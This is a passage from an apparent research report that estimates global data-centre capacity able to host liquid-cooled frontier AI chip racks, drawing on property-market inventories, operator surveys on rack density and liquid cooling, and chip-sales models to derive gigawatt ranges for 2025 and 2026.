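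Their range for sites above 10 MW also includes sites of 10 to 100 MW. They estimated that there were about 400 of these, with a range of 225 to 1,100, and an industry expert told them this was probably the right order of magnitude. They added the low ends of the two ranges, and then the high ends, to get 335 to 1,325. This is a 70% range only if the errors in both estimates always go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 70% range should be narrower.

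These counts depend on what an estimator treats as one data centre. Synergy counted 1,136 hyperscale data centres at the end of 2024 and 1,360 a year later, while Pilz and Heim started from a count of 84 for four of the largest hyperscalers. Synergy covers more companies and probably many smaller sites. A single entry on a company's public list can also be a campus with several buildings. Totals in megawatts avoid this problem, since splitting a campus into buildings doesn't change its total power.

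### Why size no longer shows what a site can host

Pilz and Heim used 10 MW as the threshold because a large AI cluster needed about that much power. Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with around 13,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, had a capacity of about 10 MW. In a simplified estimate that set aside no power for cooling, they calculated that a typical new data centre of 20 MW could power about 16,000 H100s. They added that only a small fraction of large data centres housed big AI clusters.

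Size was a fair test in 2023 because an operator with enough total power could usually host H100 servers by spreading them over more racks. A GB300 rack can't be spread out. A 20 MW site with air cooling and 8 kW per rack position passes the 10 MW test but can't host even one GB300 rack until its owner converts a hall. A new 5 MW hall with liquid cooling fails the test, although it can host 33 racks with about 2,400 GPUs, assuming 150 kW per rack including other IT equipment. Size still provides some weak evidence, because newly opened sites tend to be larger than old ones and are more likely to have liquid cooling.

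### Competing world totals

The highest recent total is 103 GW of existing capacity in 2025, from the property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026). Knight Frank, another property company, gives 60 GW of "live IT capacity" for the same year in its *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026). The lowest total is 24.4 GW of "active" IT capacity, which Gergs and Saadi (2026) of the market-research firm ABI Research estimate in *Forecasting Data Center Capacity Increases in the AI Era*.

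Two other organisations measure electricity use. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) puts data-centre consumption in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), which averages 55 GW over the 8,760 hours in a year. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, from the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), gives a "global footprint" of 67.7 GW. This must also be consumption, because IDCA says that the United States consumes 29.2 GW, or 43% of the world's consumption.

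| Source | World total | Type of power | What counts | Companies' own data centres | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | 103 GW in 2025, 115 GW forecast for 2026 | probably IT | existing capacity | yes, 31 GW | probably |
| Knight Frank | 60 GW in 2025, 74 GW forecast for 2026 | IT | live capacity | no | in part or not at all |
| Gergs and Saadi | 24.4 GW in 2025 | IT | capacity in active use, without colocation | apparently not | probably |
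| Spencer and Singh | 55 GW average in 2025 | facility | electricity consumed | yes | yes |
| IDCA | 67.7 GW in 2026 | probably facility | electricity consumed | unclear | yes, 8.5 GW |

JLL's supply charts don't specify whether capacity means IT power or facility power. IT power is more likely, since landlords usually charge for the power available to a tenant's equipment and JLL quotes its rents per kilowatt.

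Synergy publishes shares of world capacity by type of owner but sells the underlying data. Its shares closely match JLL's. Synergy attributes 48% of capacity to hyperscalers, who own almost 60% of that and lease the rest, so they own about 28% of the world total. JLL's 29 GW of hyperscaler-owned capacity is also 28% of its total. For companies' own data centres, Synergy's share is 32% and JLL's is 30%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates may not be fully independent, because JLL's report credits Synergy as a source for another chart.

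DC Byte likewise sells most of its data. Some public property-market counts cover only part of a country. CBRE, another property company, counted 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026 in primary markets, which are major American markets such as Northern Virginia and Atlanta (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). That is about a quarter of the 40.5 GW that Knight Frank forecasts for North America in 2026.

No category in the JLL, Knight Frank, ABI or IEA figures mentions cryptocurrency mining. The omission matters because Pilz and Heim attribute 15 GW to mining in 2021, more than half of the 25.7 GW that Knight Frank gives for all live data-centre supply in 2020. Mining sites have large power connections but cheap buildings, which can cost as little as $0.5 million per megawatt, compared with $5–15 million for ordinary data centres. It is therefore reasonable to exclude them when estimating what can host frontier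 chips today. But some mining companies have since moved into AI. JLL's list of recent deals between hyperscalers and specialist AI cloud companies includes about $10 billion for Iren, a former bitcoin miner. A site can therefore enter the inventories as new capacity years after it first drew power from the grid.

### Accounting for the fourfold gap

JLL's estimate of 103 GW and ABI's of 24.4 GW differ mostly because they include different owners and one counts built capacity while the other counts capacity in active use.

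JLL's total includes 31 GW in companies' own data centres. Knight Frank's only categories are colocation, buildings that hyperscalers build for themselves, and buildings that developers build for a particular tenant. Without the 31 GW, JLL's total is about 72 GW, 12 GW above Knight Frank's.

China could explain the rest. Knight Frank's list of Asian cities includes Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong but none in mainland China. DC Byte's *2026 Global Data Centre Index Report* (2026) gives Beijing 2.4 GW of live capacity, which would make it by far the largest market on that list. Knight Frank's total for Asia is 7 GW higher than the sum of its listed cities, so it may include part of China. The IEA share that Qu and colleagues cite implies that China's data centres used about 12 GW on average in 2024, so their capacity must have been higher. Leaving out even part of China could therefore account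 for the whole 12 GW gap.

ABI's figure excludes colocation as well. Removing the 42 GW of leased space from JLL's count leaves the 29 GW that hyperscalers own. ABI counts 13.8 GW of active capacity for "Tier One" hyperscalers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, about half of JLL's 29 GW. The two groups of companies may differ somewhat, but ABI also reports that these companies have much more capacity available than they actively use. The other 10.6 GW in ABI's total belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI cloud specialists and government clouds.

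Such a large gap is compatible with JLL's global occupancy rate of 97%, because occupancy measures leased space. A tenant who rents 10 MW and uses 4 MW occupies all 10 MW, and hyperscalers often secure space well before they need it. Active use can therefore be low when there is almost no space left to rent. Built or live capacity is a better base than active capacity for estimating ready capacity, which includes empty halls with live power.

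The IEA's figure is a partial check on JLL's, because average consumption equals IT capacity × PUE × load factor, where the load factor is average use as a share of the maximum. With a PUE of 1.3, a plausible world average, JLL's 103 GW of IT power would need a load factor of 41% to match the IEA's 55 GW. If the 103 GW were facility power, the load factor would be 54%. Pilz and Heim assumed 50% for large sites, so the 103 GW could be either IT power or facility power. The IEA publishes its own figures for installed capacity, PUE and load factor in a data file.

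The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* uses projected server shipments, rather than a count of buildings, as the main input to its model. The advantage of this method is that it covers servers in buildings that no property database lists. The report acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" even about current consumption.

IDCA's total is about 20% higher than the IEA's. A year's growth would explain most of the difference, since Spencer and Singh found that consumption grew by 17% in 2025. IDCA's national figures are harder to accept, because its 5.5 GW for Germany and 2 GW for the United Kingdom add up to 7.5 GW, more than the IEA figures imply for all of Europe. Qu and colleagues cite IEA figures that give Europe 15% of world consumption, which works out at about 7 GW in 2024.

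The date of a total matters almost as much as its definition. Knight Frank's figure rose from 50.3 GW in 2024 to 60 GW in 2025, and the firm expected 23% growth in 2026. Comparing chips installed by late 2026 with a 2025 total would therefore considerably overstate the chips' share of capacity.

### "AI-ready" and similar labels

An inventory that marked which capacity could host racks of frontier AI chips would answer much of the question. Property companies use labels such as "AI-ready" and "high-density", but mostly loosely. Knight Frank mentions the high construction costs of "AI-ready facilities" without defining the term, and its table of live capacity has no separate column for them.

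JLL comes closer to a definition. It advises investors to favour "AI-capable" buildings that can support liquid cooling and higher densities, and says AI training needs 40 to more than 100 kW per rack. But its supply totals don't count these buildings separately. The lower figure, 40 kW, would also be too low a threshold for the newest chips, since a GB300 rack draws more than three times as much.

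JLL and ABI also divide capacity by workload. JLL estimates that AI made up about a quarter of workloads in 2025, and ABI expects 38% in 2026. These shares describe what the computers are doing, so they don't show which halls could take frontier racks.

The IEA has a separate inventory of AI sites, which it tracks by satellite. Spencer and Singh call them "AI factories", meaning advanced data centres designed specifically for AI. The capacity of these sites more than tripled in 18 months. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

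The IEA's definition depends on what a building is for, so it would include a site designed in 2022 for air-cooled GPUs but exclude a liquid-cooled hall inside an older cloud data centre. It is still the most useful of these labels, because most large sites built for AI in the past two years were probably designed for liquid cooling.

Nvidia certifies data centres as AI-ready, as Pilz and Heim noted in 2023. A certificate can involve a real technical check, but its usefulness depends on its date, because one based on H100 servers would not show whether a hall has the cooling pipes and power for a GB300.

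### What inventories record

Inventories show where capacity is, how large the sites are and who owns them. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Market Tracker*, which includes Synergy's data, lists sites by operator, region, country, city and ownership, and gives capacity in megawatts and the average IT load per site. Attwood's inventory also includes floor space and investor type. Neither inventory's description mentions rack density or cooling type. Both can vary from hall to hall and change when a tenant installs new equipment, so they are hard to record in a database with one row per site.

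Knowing who owns a data centre helps in estimating how much capacity could host frontier AI chips, because hyperscalers can usually convert their own buildings, 29 GW by JLL's count, more easily than landlords can convert the 42 GW of leased space.

Some inventories can also be used to estimate the age of the stock. If Knight Frank's forecast for 2026 is right, capacity will have grown by 23 GW since 2024, so roughly a third of the 74 GW will be less than about two years old. New halls are the most likely to suit racks like the GB200, but many of them house ordinary cloud servers. Age is also a weak guide to whether older buildings are suitable, because owners keep upgrading them. JLL estimates that 65% of data centres have had a major renovation by their tenth year, most often to cooling or power. An inventory that records only opening dates would miss these upgrades.

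Researchers sometimes have to model the technical details they need. Qu and colleagues took the locations and capacities of 12,445 data-centre clusters from the directory DataCentreMap. They modelled cooling by sorting the sites into ten typical set-ups for small, midsize and large facilities, then using local weather data to calculate how much electricity and water each would need. This method suits their study of where to build new data centres, but it can't identify which existing halls have liquid cooling at the rack.

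## What operators report about rack density and liquid cooling

Inventories rarely record rack density or cooling, but data-centre operators know both, and a few research firms ask them. The Uptime Institute, which also certifies data centres, has surveyed owners and operators every year for sixteen years.

### Rack density in 2026

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 801 people at data-centre owners and operators. They responded online or by email between March and May 2026, each describing the data centre they work in or know best. According to Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 53% of them work at enterprise data centres, 21% for colocation firms and 6% for cloud, hosting or software companies. The United States and Canada account for 24% of respondents, Europe for 28% and China for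 9%.

Uptime asked for the power of the most common rack at each site and of the densest one.

| Power per rack | Most common rack (679 answers) | Densest rack (676 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 kW | 69% | 25% |
| 10–19 kW | 20% | 36% |
| 20–49 kW | 8% | 26% |
| 50 kW or more | 3% | 13% |

The most common rack density is a poor indicator of how much frontier hardware a site holds. An operator with 900 racks at 8 kW and 50 GB300 racks at 132 kW on one site would report 8 kW, although the GB300 racks would use 6.6 of the site's 13.8 MW. The highest rack density can overstate the amount of frontier hardware, since a single test rack is enough to put a whole site in the top band.

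An NVL72 rack draws far more than 50 kW, so at most 13% of these sites had one. More than 13% could have had air-cooled B200 servers, which can go in racks well below 50 kW.

The average of the "most common" densities operators reported is just over 11 kW. Without the sites where the typical rack exceeds 30 kW, it is 7.8 kW. Those sites gave about 6% of the answers, so their typical racks must average roughly 60 kW to raise the overall average to 11 kW. Density is rising slowly at the other sites, where the equivalent average was 7.5 kW in 2025. Racks of 4 to 5 kW are still the most common, as they have been for more than a decade.

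Density has risen faster at the top end:

| Year | Answers | Sites with no rack of 30 kW or more | Sites with a rack of 50 kW or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 687 | 86% | 6% |
| 2024 | 721 | 83% | 8% |
| 2025 | 709 | 82% | 9–10% |
| 2026 | 676 | 76% | 13% |

Uptime has published both 9% and 10% for 2025, probably because of rounding. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) concluded from that year's small change that supercomputers and AI training systems were "concentrated in relatively few sites". The 2026 report also describes dedicated AI facilities as few compared with conventional data centres.

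### What operators mean by "high-density"

In the 2026 survey, 52% of respondents said their data centre had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment in the past 12 months, and 70% planned to do so in the next 12. Many of these projects were conversions. Some 29% had upgraded existing space, including 12% who had also built new space, and 39% planned upgrades.

"High-density" usually means much less power than a frontier rack draws, so these figures do not show that a great deal of capacity is ready for frontier racks. When the Uptime Institute asked the same question a year earlier, it gave AI hardware and technical computing as examples but no threshold in kilowatts (*Data Center Density and Public Cloud Survey Results*, 2025). In their own analysis, Donnellan and colleagues put the lower bound of high density at 30 kW, less than a quarter of what a GB300 rack draws.

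Many respondents probably had even lower densities in mind. Only 24% of sites had any rack of 30 kW or more in 2026, so more than half of those with new or upgraded high-density space had no rack that dense. Some of the space may have been waiting for equipment, but much of it was probably for racks of 10 to 30 kW. When asked what drove their densest racks, 59% of respondents named ordinary business software such as databases, while 21% named training generative AI and 21% named running it.

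Even racks that operators use for AI vary widely in density. Uptime Institute (2025) asked about 70 operators for the average density of their AI hardware. The answers ranged from under 10 kW to over 50 kW, and no band accounted for more than 27% of them.

### How many use liquid cooling, and for how much

Liquid cooling is a stricter test than density, because an NVL72 rack cannot run without it. Uptime Institute (2024) found that 22% of owners and operators worked for an organisation that used direct liquid cooling in some of its data centres. Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025) reports the same share a year later. It also reports that 75% of organisations used conventional air-conditioning units around the edge of the room.

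The 2025 share depends on the question. The 22% comes from a question that asked 512 people to select every type of cooling their organisation used. Uptime Institute's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) reports 18% from the same survey, based on 388 people, with another 62% considering liquid cooling. Uptime Institute's *2026 Cooling Systems Survey* covered 1,034 people, but Uptime sells the results to subscribers.

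These are shares of organisations, so a bank with ten data centres and one liquid-cooled rack counts as a user. Of the 94 users in the 2024 survey, 48% had liquid cooling on fewer than a tenth of their racks. Only 5% of users, or about 1% of all organisations surveyed, had a data centre that relied mainly on it. Some users had other kinds of liquid cooling, such as tanks that immerse whole servers in fluid. About 64% of users, or 14% of all organisations, had water-cooled cold plates, the kind closest to those in an NVL72 rack.

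Organisations with larger data centres are more likely to use liquid cooling. In 2024, 12% of organisations whose largest data centre was under 5 MW used it, compared with 27% of those whose largest was 5 to 20 MW and 38% of those whose largest was 20 MW or more. Counting every organisation equally therefore gives too little weight to the owners most likely to have liquid cooling.

This helps to explain why the share of organisations using liquid cooling stayed flat while sales boomed. The liquid-cooling market nearly doubled in 2025, to almost $3 billion, according to a Dell'Oro estimate reported by Network World (2026). Uptime Institute's *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (2026) describes deployment for generative AI on an unprecedented scale. But Uptime Institute's *Liquid cooling will not outgrow its high-density niche* (2026) finds that liquid cooling is still overwhelmingly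 concentrated where air cooling is no longer practical. A hyperscaler that already uses liquid cooling can install another 10,000 liquid-cooled racks without raising the share of organisations that use it.

Respondents to the 2025 survey could also name up to two obstacles to liquid cooling. They most often chose a lack of standardisation (39%), cost (38%) and doubts about reliability (35%). When asked what makes a liquid-cooling system viable, 46% chose how easily it fits into existing infrastructure, the most common answer. This supports the view that conversion is the hard part, but many of the answers came from people who were not operators. At least 861 people answered each question, and only about 420 of the survey's 1,033 respondents were enterprise, colocation or cloud operators. Most of the others worked for engineering firms, consultancies and suppliers.

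### Different answers from IT managers

451 Research, owned by S&P Global, surveyed 985 IT decision-makers in November and December 2025 (Liu, 2026, *Data center infrastructure is rapidly evolving to meet AI workload demands*). Of these, 63% said their data centre already supported AI, and another 19% planned to support it within 12 months.

That 63% is compatible with Uptime's 13% for racks of 50 kW or more, because an IT manager can truthfully say that a data centre supports AI even if it runs only a small model on one air-cooled server.

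The cooling answers are harder to believe. Among respondents with AI workloads, 49% reported two-phase immersion, in which servers sit in a fluid that boils as it absorbs their heat. Only 36% reported single-phase cold plates, the standard method in Nvidia's racks. In Uptime's 2024 survey, little more than a tenth of liquid-cooling users reported two-phase immersion. IT managers may know less about cooling equipment than the people who maintain it, and some may have reported systems they were only testing or planning. Uptime's respondents are the better source on cooling because more of them work with the building itself.

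*2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure* (Morgan, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) reports on a smaller 451 Research survey, covering plans at 100 organisations that used only air cooling in their main data centre. Of these, 21% planned to add liquid cooling within 12 months, up from 13% in the previous year's survey, and 42% had no plans to add it at all. With 100 answers, the 21% could be off by 8 percentage points either way by chance, so the increase may not be real.

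Operators also seem to plan more than they build. If 13% of air-cooled organisations had added liquid cooling within a year of the 2024 survey, the share of Uptime's respondents using it should have risen from 22% to about 32%, but it stayed at 22% or fell. This check is rough because the two firms survey different people, but it is a reason to discount the plans for high-density space that 70% of Uptime's respondents report.

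### Sampling error and missing answers

For a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of answers. For the 13% of sites with a rack of 50 kW or more, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/676) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, which gives a range of about 10.5% to 15.5%.

By the same method, the margin of error on the change from 2025 to 2026 is about 3.4 points, so a rise from 10% to 13% could be chance. The 7-point rise since 2023 is too large to be chance.

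Self-selection is a bigger problem than sampling error, however, because Uptime does not draw a random sample. People choose whether to take part and which questions to answer. Of the 801 respondents, 125 gave no figure for their densest rack. If none of those 125 had a rack of 50 kW or more, the share of all respondents with such a rack would be 11%, and if all of them did, it would be 27%. Neither extreme is likely, but this range is more than three times as wide as the one from sampling error, and it does not account for people who did not respond to the survey.

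Uptime's survey under-represents hyperscalers and North America. Hyperscalers have 48% of the world's capacity by Synergy's estimate, but only 6% of respondents work for cloud, hosting or software companies of any size. North America accounts for 24% of respondents, while the United States alone accounts for about 45% of the electricity that data centres use. Both gaps probably make racks at the survey's average site less dense than those in the average megawatt of global capacity.

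The survey covers some hyperscale equipment housed in rented colocation space. In 2025, 62% of 151 colocation respondents said their site hosted at least one of eight large technology companies. The mix of respondents changes from year to year. Colocation firms supplied 29% of respondents in 2025 and 21% in 2026, while the share from enterprise sites rose from 46% to 53%. Sites with at least 30 MW of IT capacity rose from 12% of the sample in 2023 to 24% in 2026, so some of the rise in peak density may reflect more large sites in the sample.

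### From sites to megawatts

Even a perfect survey of sites would give only the share of sites, not the share of capacity. Suppose a region has nine ordinary data centres of 3 MW each and one 300 MW AI data centre full of frontier racks. The AI data centre is 10% of the sites but 92% of the capacity (300 ÷ 327). If its operator doesn't reply to the survey, both shares come out as 0%.

Uptime's actual published answers are consistent with almost as wide a range. If the 13% of sites with a rack of 50 kW or more are on average ten times as large as the others, they have 60% of the total power. The capacity-weighted share is then 60% if dense racks use all of that power, and 3% if they use only a twentieth of it.

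Uptime Institute sells subscribers data files from its *2026 Global Data Center Survey* that break down the answers by region, type of organisation and size of data centre. An analyst could use the breakdown by size to weight each group of sites by its share of world capacity. The analyst would still have to guess how much of each site the dense racks occupy, and could do little about the largest sites if their operators never reply.

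### Installed racks and suitable halls

Uptime asks about the density of racks that operators have already deployed, so the answers are closer to a measure of capacity in use than of ready capacity. An operator that has just finished a 20 MW liquid-cooled hall and is waiting for chips may correctly report that the site's densest rack draws 15 kW. The density figures would then reflect none of the hall's 20 MW of ready capacity.

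Surveys can therefore understate ready capacity, even though counting whole sites tends to overstate it. The question about liquid cooling is a slightly better guide, because pipes and pumps can stay in place when racks change. But most respondents in 2025 thought liquid cooling became necessary above about 20 kW per rack, so some of the systems they reported may serve racks that draw far less power than a GB300 rack. It would be more useful to ask operators how many megawatts of powered hall space could take 132 kW liquid-cooled racks today.

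## Estimating hosted power from chip and server sales

Hyperscalers that rarely answer surveys still buy chips, and most chip sellers publish their revenue. A running chip must be in a building that can power and cool it, so the total power used by running chips is a lower limit on hosting capacity.

The limit applies only to the kind of chip counted. A building full of H100s may not be able to host a GB200 rack, so anyone estimating capacity for frontier chips has to count them separately from other chips.

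### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed open estimate of AI chip sales. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's AI computing revenue among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each model's share by its average price. In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's revenue from Blackwell chips was about $11 billion. At $37,000 each, near the middle of Epoch AI's price range for the GB200's GPUs, that is about 300,000 GPUs. Each has a thermal design power of 1,200 W, so together they can draw 0.36 GW.

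Epoch AI's model can be checked against totals published by Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Huang counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the usual count is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Its Blackwell figure is 15% too low, which matters here because those are the frontier chips.

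Google's chips are harder to count. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to TPUs. It estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a v6e chip and $12,000 for an Ironwood, so $12 billion could buy 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million Ironwoods.

Indirect estimates can be far off. Epoch AI first put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, working mainly from the size of Amazon's data centres, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. For Huawei, figures for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

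### What the 2.5 multiplier contains

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW. Its researchers multiplied the chips' total thermal design power by 2.5 to cover everything else on the site. They had only partial data for the last quarter of 2025, so they assumed that sales by Nvidia, Google and AMD kept growing at their average rate since early 2024.

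The figure of 2.5 is for a data centre full of GB200 NVL72 racks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the figures for the computing equipment, and dividing these out of the 2.5 leaves a factor of about 1.43 for cooling and electrical losses.

| What the power covers | Watts per GB200 GPU | Multiple of chip power |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU alone | 1,200 | 1 |
| Its share of the whole rack, with processors, memory and switches | 1,833 | 1.53 |
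| Other IT equipment, such as storage and networking (× 1.14) | 2,090 | 1.74 |
| Cooling and electrical losses (× 1.43) | 3,000 | 2.5 |

The same stock of chips is therefore 12 GW of chip power, 21 GW of IT power or 30 GW of facility power.

The 1.43 is probably too high for this stock. Epoch AI itself assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, who buy a large share of AI chips, and at 1.2 the facility power would be 25 GW. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates an annual average PUE of 1.145 for American data centres that serve AI equipment, though the peak ratio would be somewhat higher. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives the GPUs' share of energy in hyperscale data centres as 50 to 60%, which would put the whole multiplier at 2 or less.

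The 1.74 ratio is more reliable, although it also varies by chip generation. An H100 is rated at 700 W but accounts for 1,453 W of IT power, or 2.08 times its rating. For the GB300 the ratio is about 1.6, if each GPU is rated at 1,400 W. Using the GB200's ratio for every chip therefore understates the power of older chips, by about 1 GW for the 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, and overstates that of the newest ones. The 21 GW of IT power is still the best of the three figures to compare with inventories, because most inventories are in IT power and the figure doesn't depend on the doubtful 1.43.

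The multiplier also helps explain why press reports of "over 10 GW" and 30 GW can describe similar stocks. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of all tracked chips at over 10 GW, before server and data-centre overheads. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the 10 GW as what the hardware "collectively requires", without mentioning the overheads. Multiplying by 2.5 to include them gives more than 25 GW. The rest of the gap is probably due to the estimates' different dates. The January total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's later figure for the end of 2025 is about 20 million.

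### Totals for 2026

Published figures for 2026 are vaguer. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI's power use in mid-2026 at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York State's peak of about 31 GW. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a July *New York Times* article that cites Epoch AI for a figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres. Since Epoch AI also gives 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, the newspaper may have used that older total.

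Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year came to about 13 million. As a rough estimate, 2.5-fold growth in 2026 would bring annual sales to about 33 million and the total stock to 53 million by the end of the year.

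Nearly all of Nvidia's sales in 2026 should be Blackwell chips, since the company had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of its July quarter. Epoch AI counts a GB200 GPU as 2.53 H100-equivalents with 2,090 W of IT power. At that efficiency, the 33 million H100-equivalents would need about 27 GW. Adding the 21 GW from earlier years gives 48 GW of IT power for all AI chips sold by the end of 2026. Facility power would be 58 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 69 GW at 1.43.

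The total depends on how fast sales grow. If they only doubled in 2026, it would be 43 GW of IT power instead of 48. The method still fits Ostrovsky's mid-year figure. If chips take a quarter to install, those running in June were sold by the end of March, and by this calculation they needed about 26 GW of IT power, or 31 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

### Separating out the liquid-cooled racks

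Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Its revenue from AI computing averaged $12.3 billion a month over the previous nine months. At that rate, and at about $40,000 per GPU, it would have shipped around 600,000 more in November and December. The total of 3.6 million GPUs would need 7.5 GW of IT power.

Not all Blackwell GPUs are in NVL72 racks, because Nvidia also sells them in eight-GPU servers that can be air-cooled. Epoch AI calls the NVL72 "overwhelmingly" the most popular form, citing Nvidia's statement that by April 2025 hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of these racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a week. Smith and colleagues are more cautious. Using data from the research firm Omdia, they assume that NVL72-type servers held 55% of Blackwell-class GPUs in 2024 and will hold 75% in 2026, which suggests about 65% in 2025.

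With a share of 65 to 90%, NVL72 racks account for about 5 to 7 GW of the 21 GW of IT power sold by the end of 2025, or between a quarter and a third. Hopper GPUs account for about another 6 GW, so counting both generations together would roughly double the apparent capacity for hosting frontier chips.

The share probably rose quickly in 2026. Nvidia had sold about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025. If it also supplied two-thirds of the 33 million H100-equivalents added in 2026, it sold about 8.7 million Blackwell GPUs that year, which need 18 GW of IT power. If 75 to 90% of those GPUs were in NVL72 racks, the running total is 18 to 23 GW.

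That leaves out other frontier chips. Google's Ironwood needs liquid cooling, but Epoch AI expects most of its growth to come in 2026. Even if a quarter of Google's 2025 TPU spending went on Ironwood, it would have bought only 250,000 chips, which draw less than 0.3 GW by Google's figure. Each further million chips would add about 1.1 GW. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips need about 1.2 GW of IT power, but they are no longer Amazon's latest, and because they are air-cooled, they are not evidence of liquid-cooled capacity.

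The investment firm Air Street's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) comes closer to directly measuring capacity in use. It counts Nvidia GPUs by owner up to July 2026 and lists the Grace-Blackwell chips that go into NVL72 racks separately. It also separates deployed GPUs from those still being installed or only announced.

### From chips sold to chips running

The largest correction is for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But the full delay is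 longer than the installation time, because Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, well before the finished rack reaches a data centre.

The correction is proportionally larger for frontier chips, because the chips still waiting are the newest ones. A one-quarter delay removes 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20% of the total. If two-thirds of those were Nvidia's and nearly all were Blackwell, the delay removes about 1 million of the 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs, which is almost 30%. The same reasoning gives these ranges for NVL72 racks:

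| IT power of NVL72 racks | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 5–7 GW | 18–23 GW |
| Running, if the delay is one quarter | 3.5–5 GW | 14–18 GW |
| Running, if the delay is two quarters | 2–3 GW | 10–13 GW |

The ranges reflect only uncertainty about the share of Blackwell GPUs in NVL72 racks. Accounting for possible errors in the sales figures and the growth rate would widen them.

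**Storage.** Racks sitting in warehouses, like Amazon's, are a case of long delay between sale and use. An estimator who has already assumed a two-quarter delay risks double-counting if they also subtract these racks. The two-quarter figure is itself an assumption, and a shortage of powered buildings would make the actual delay longer.

**Retirements.** Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average, and also test a four-year lifetime. Some industry experts have reported lifetimes of one to three years, while Google says it still has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Retirements have little effect on the total because sales have grown so fast. Nvidia's AI computing revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. If all of it came from A100s at about $12,000 each, removing those chips would cut the 21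 GW by less than 1 GW. Subtracting retired chips would not change the estimate for NVL72 racks, since the oldest are only about two years old.

Smuggling distorts estimates for individual countries but not the world total, because Nvidia records the same revenue whether a GPU stays with its buyer or a smuggler takes it to China. Chips from companies that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Intel, Cerebras and Microsoft, probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Their share of electrical power could be higher, because some of these chips do less computation per watt. For example, Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, and most are probably early models far weaker than an H100.

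**Rated and actual draw.** Chips rarely all run at full power at once, so the world's AI hardware uses much less than 30 GW on average. Hosting capacity has to cover the highest load, so estimates of it should not be lowered to match average use.

### Energy models built on server shipments

Energy researchers use similar sales data, but to estimate how much electricity data centres consume in a year. The IEA's model, which produced the 485 TWh figure for 2025, uses server shipments. Smith and colleagues describe their version for the United States in detail.

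They buy shipment figures from the market-research firm IDC and calculate how many servers are in service by adding each year's shipments and subtracting servers that have reached the end of their assumed life. This gives 30.9 million servers for 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips. They count an NVL72 rack as 18 servers with four GPUs each. They estimate average power use for each type of server, add storage and networking equipment, and multiply by a PUE for the kind of building. The result for 2024 is 192 TWh, or 4.7% of American electricity use.

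The two models give similar figures for 2025. Smith and colleagues project growth of 22%, to about 234 TWh. A US share of about 45% of the IEA's world total would be 218 TWh. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models depend on the same kind of shipment data. Those data can change greatly between editions, and IDC's recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than its earlier ones. IDC also assigns every custom AI chip to the United States, though Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

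### Why energy use does not give capacity

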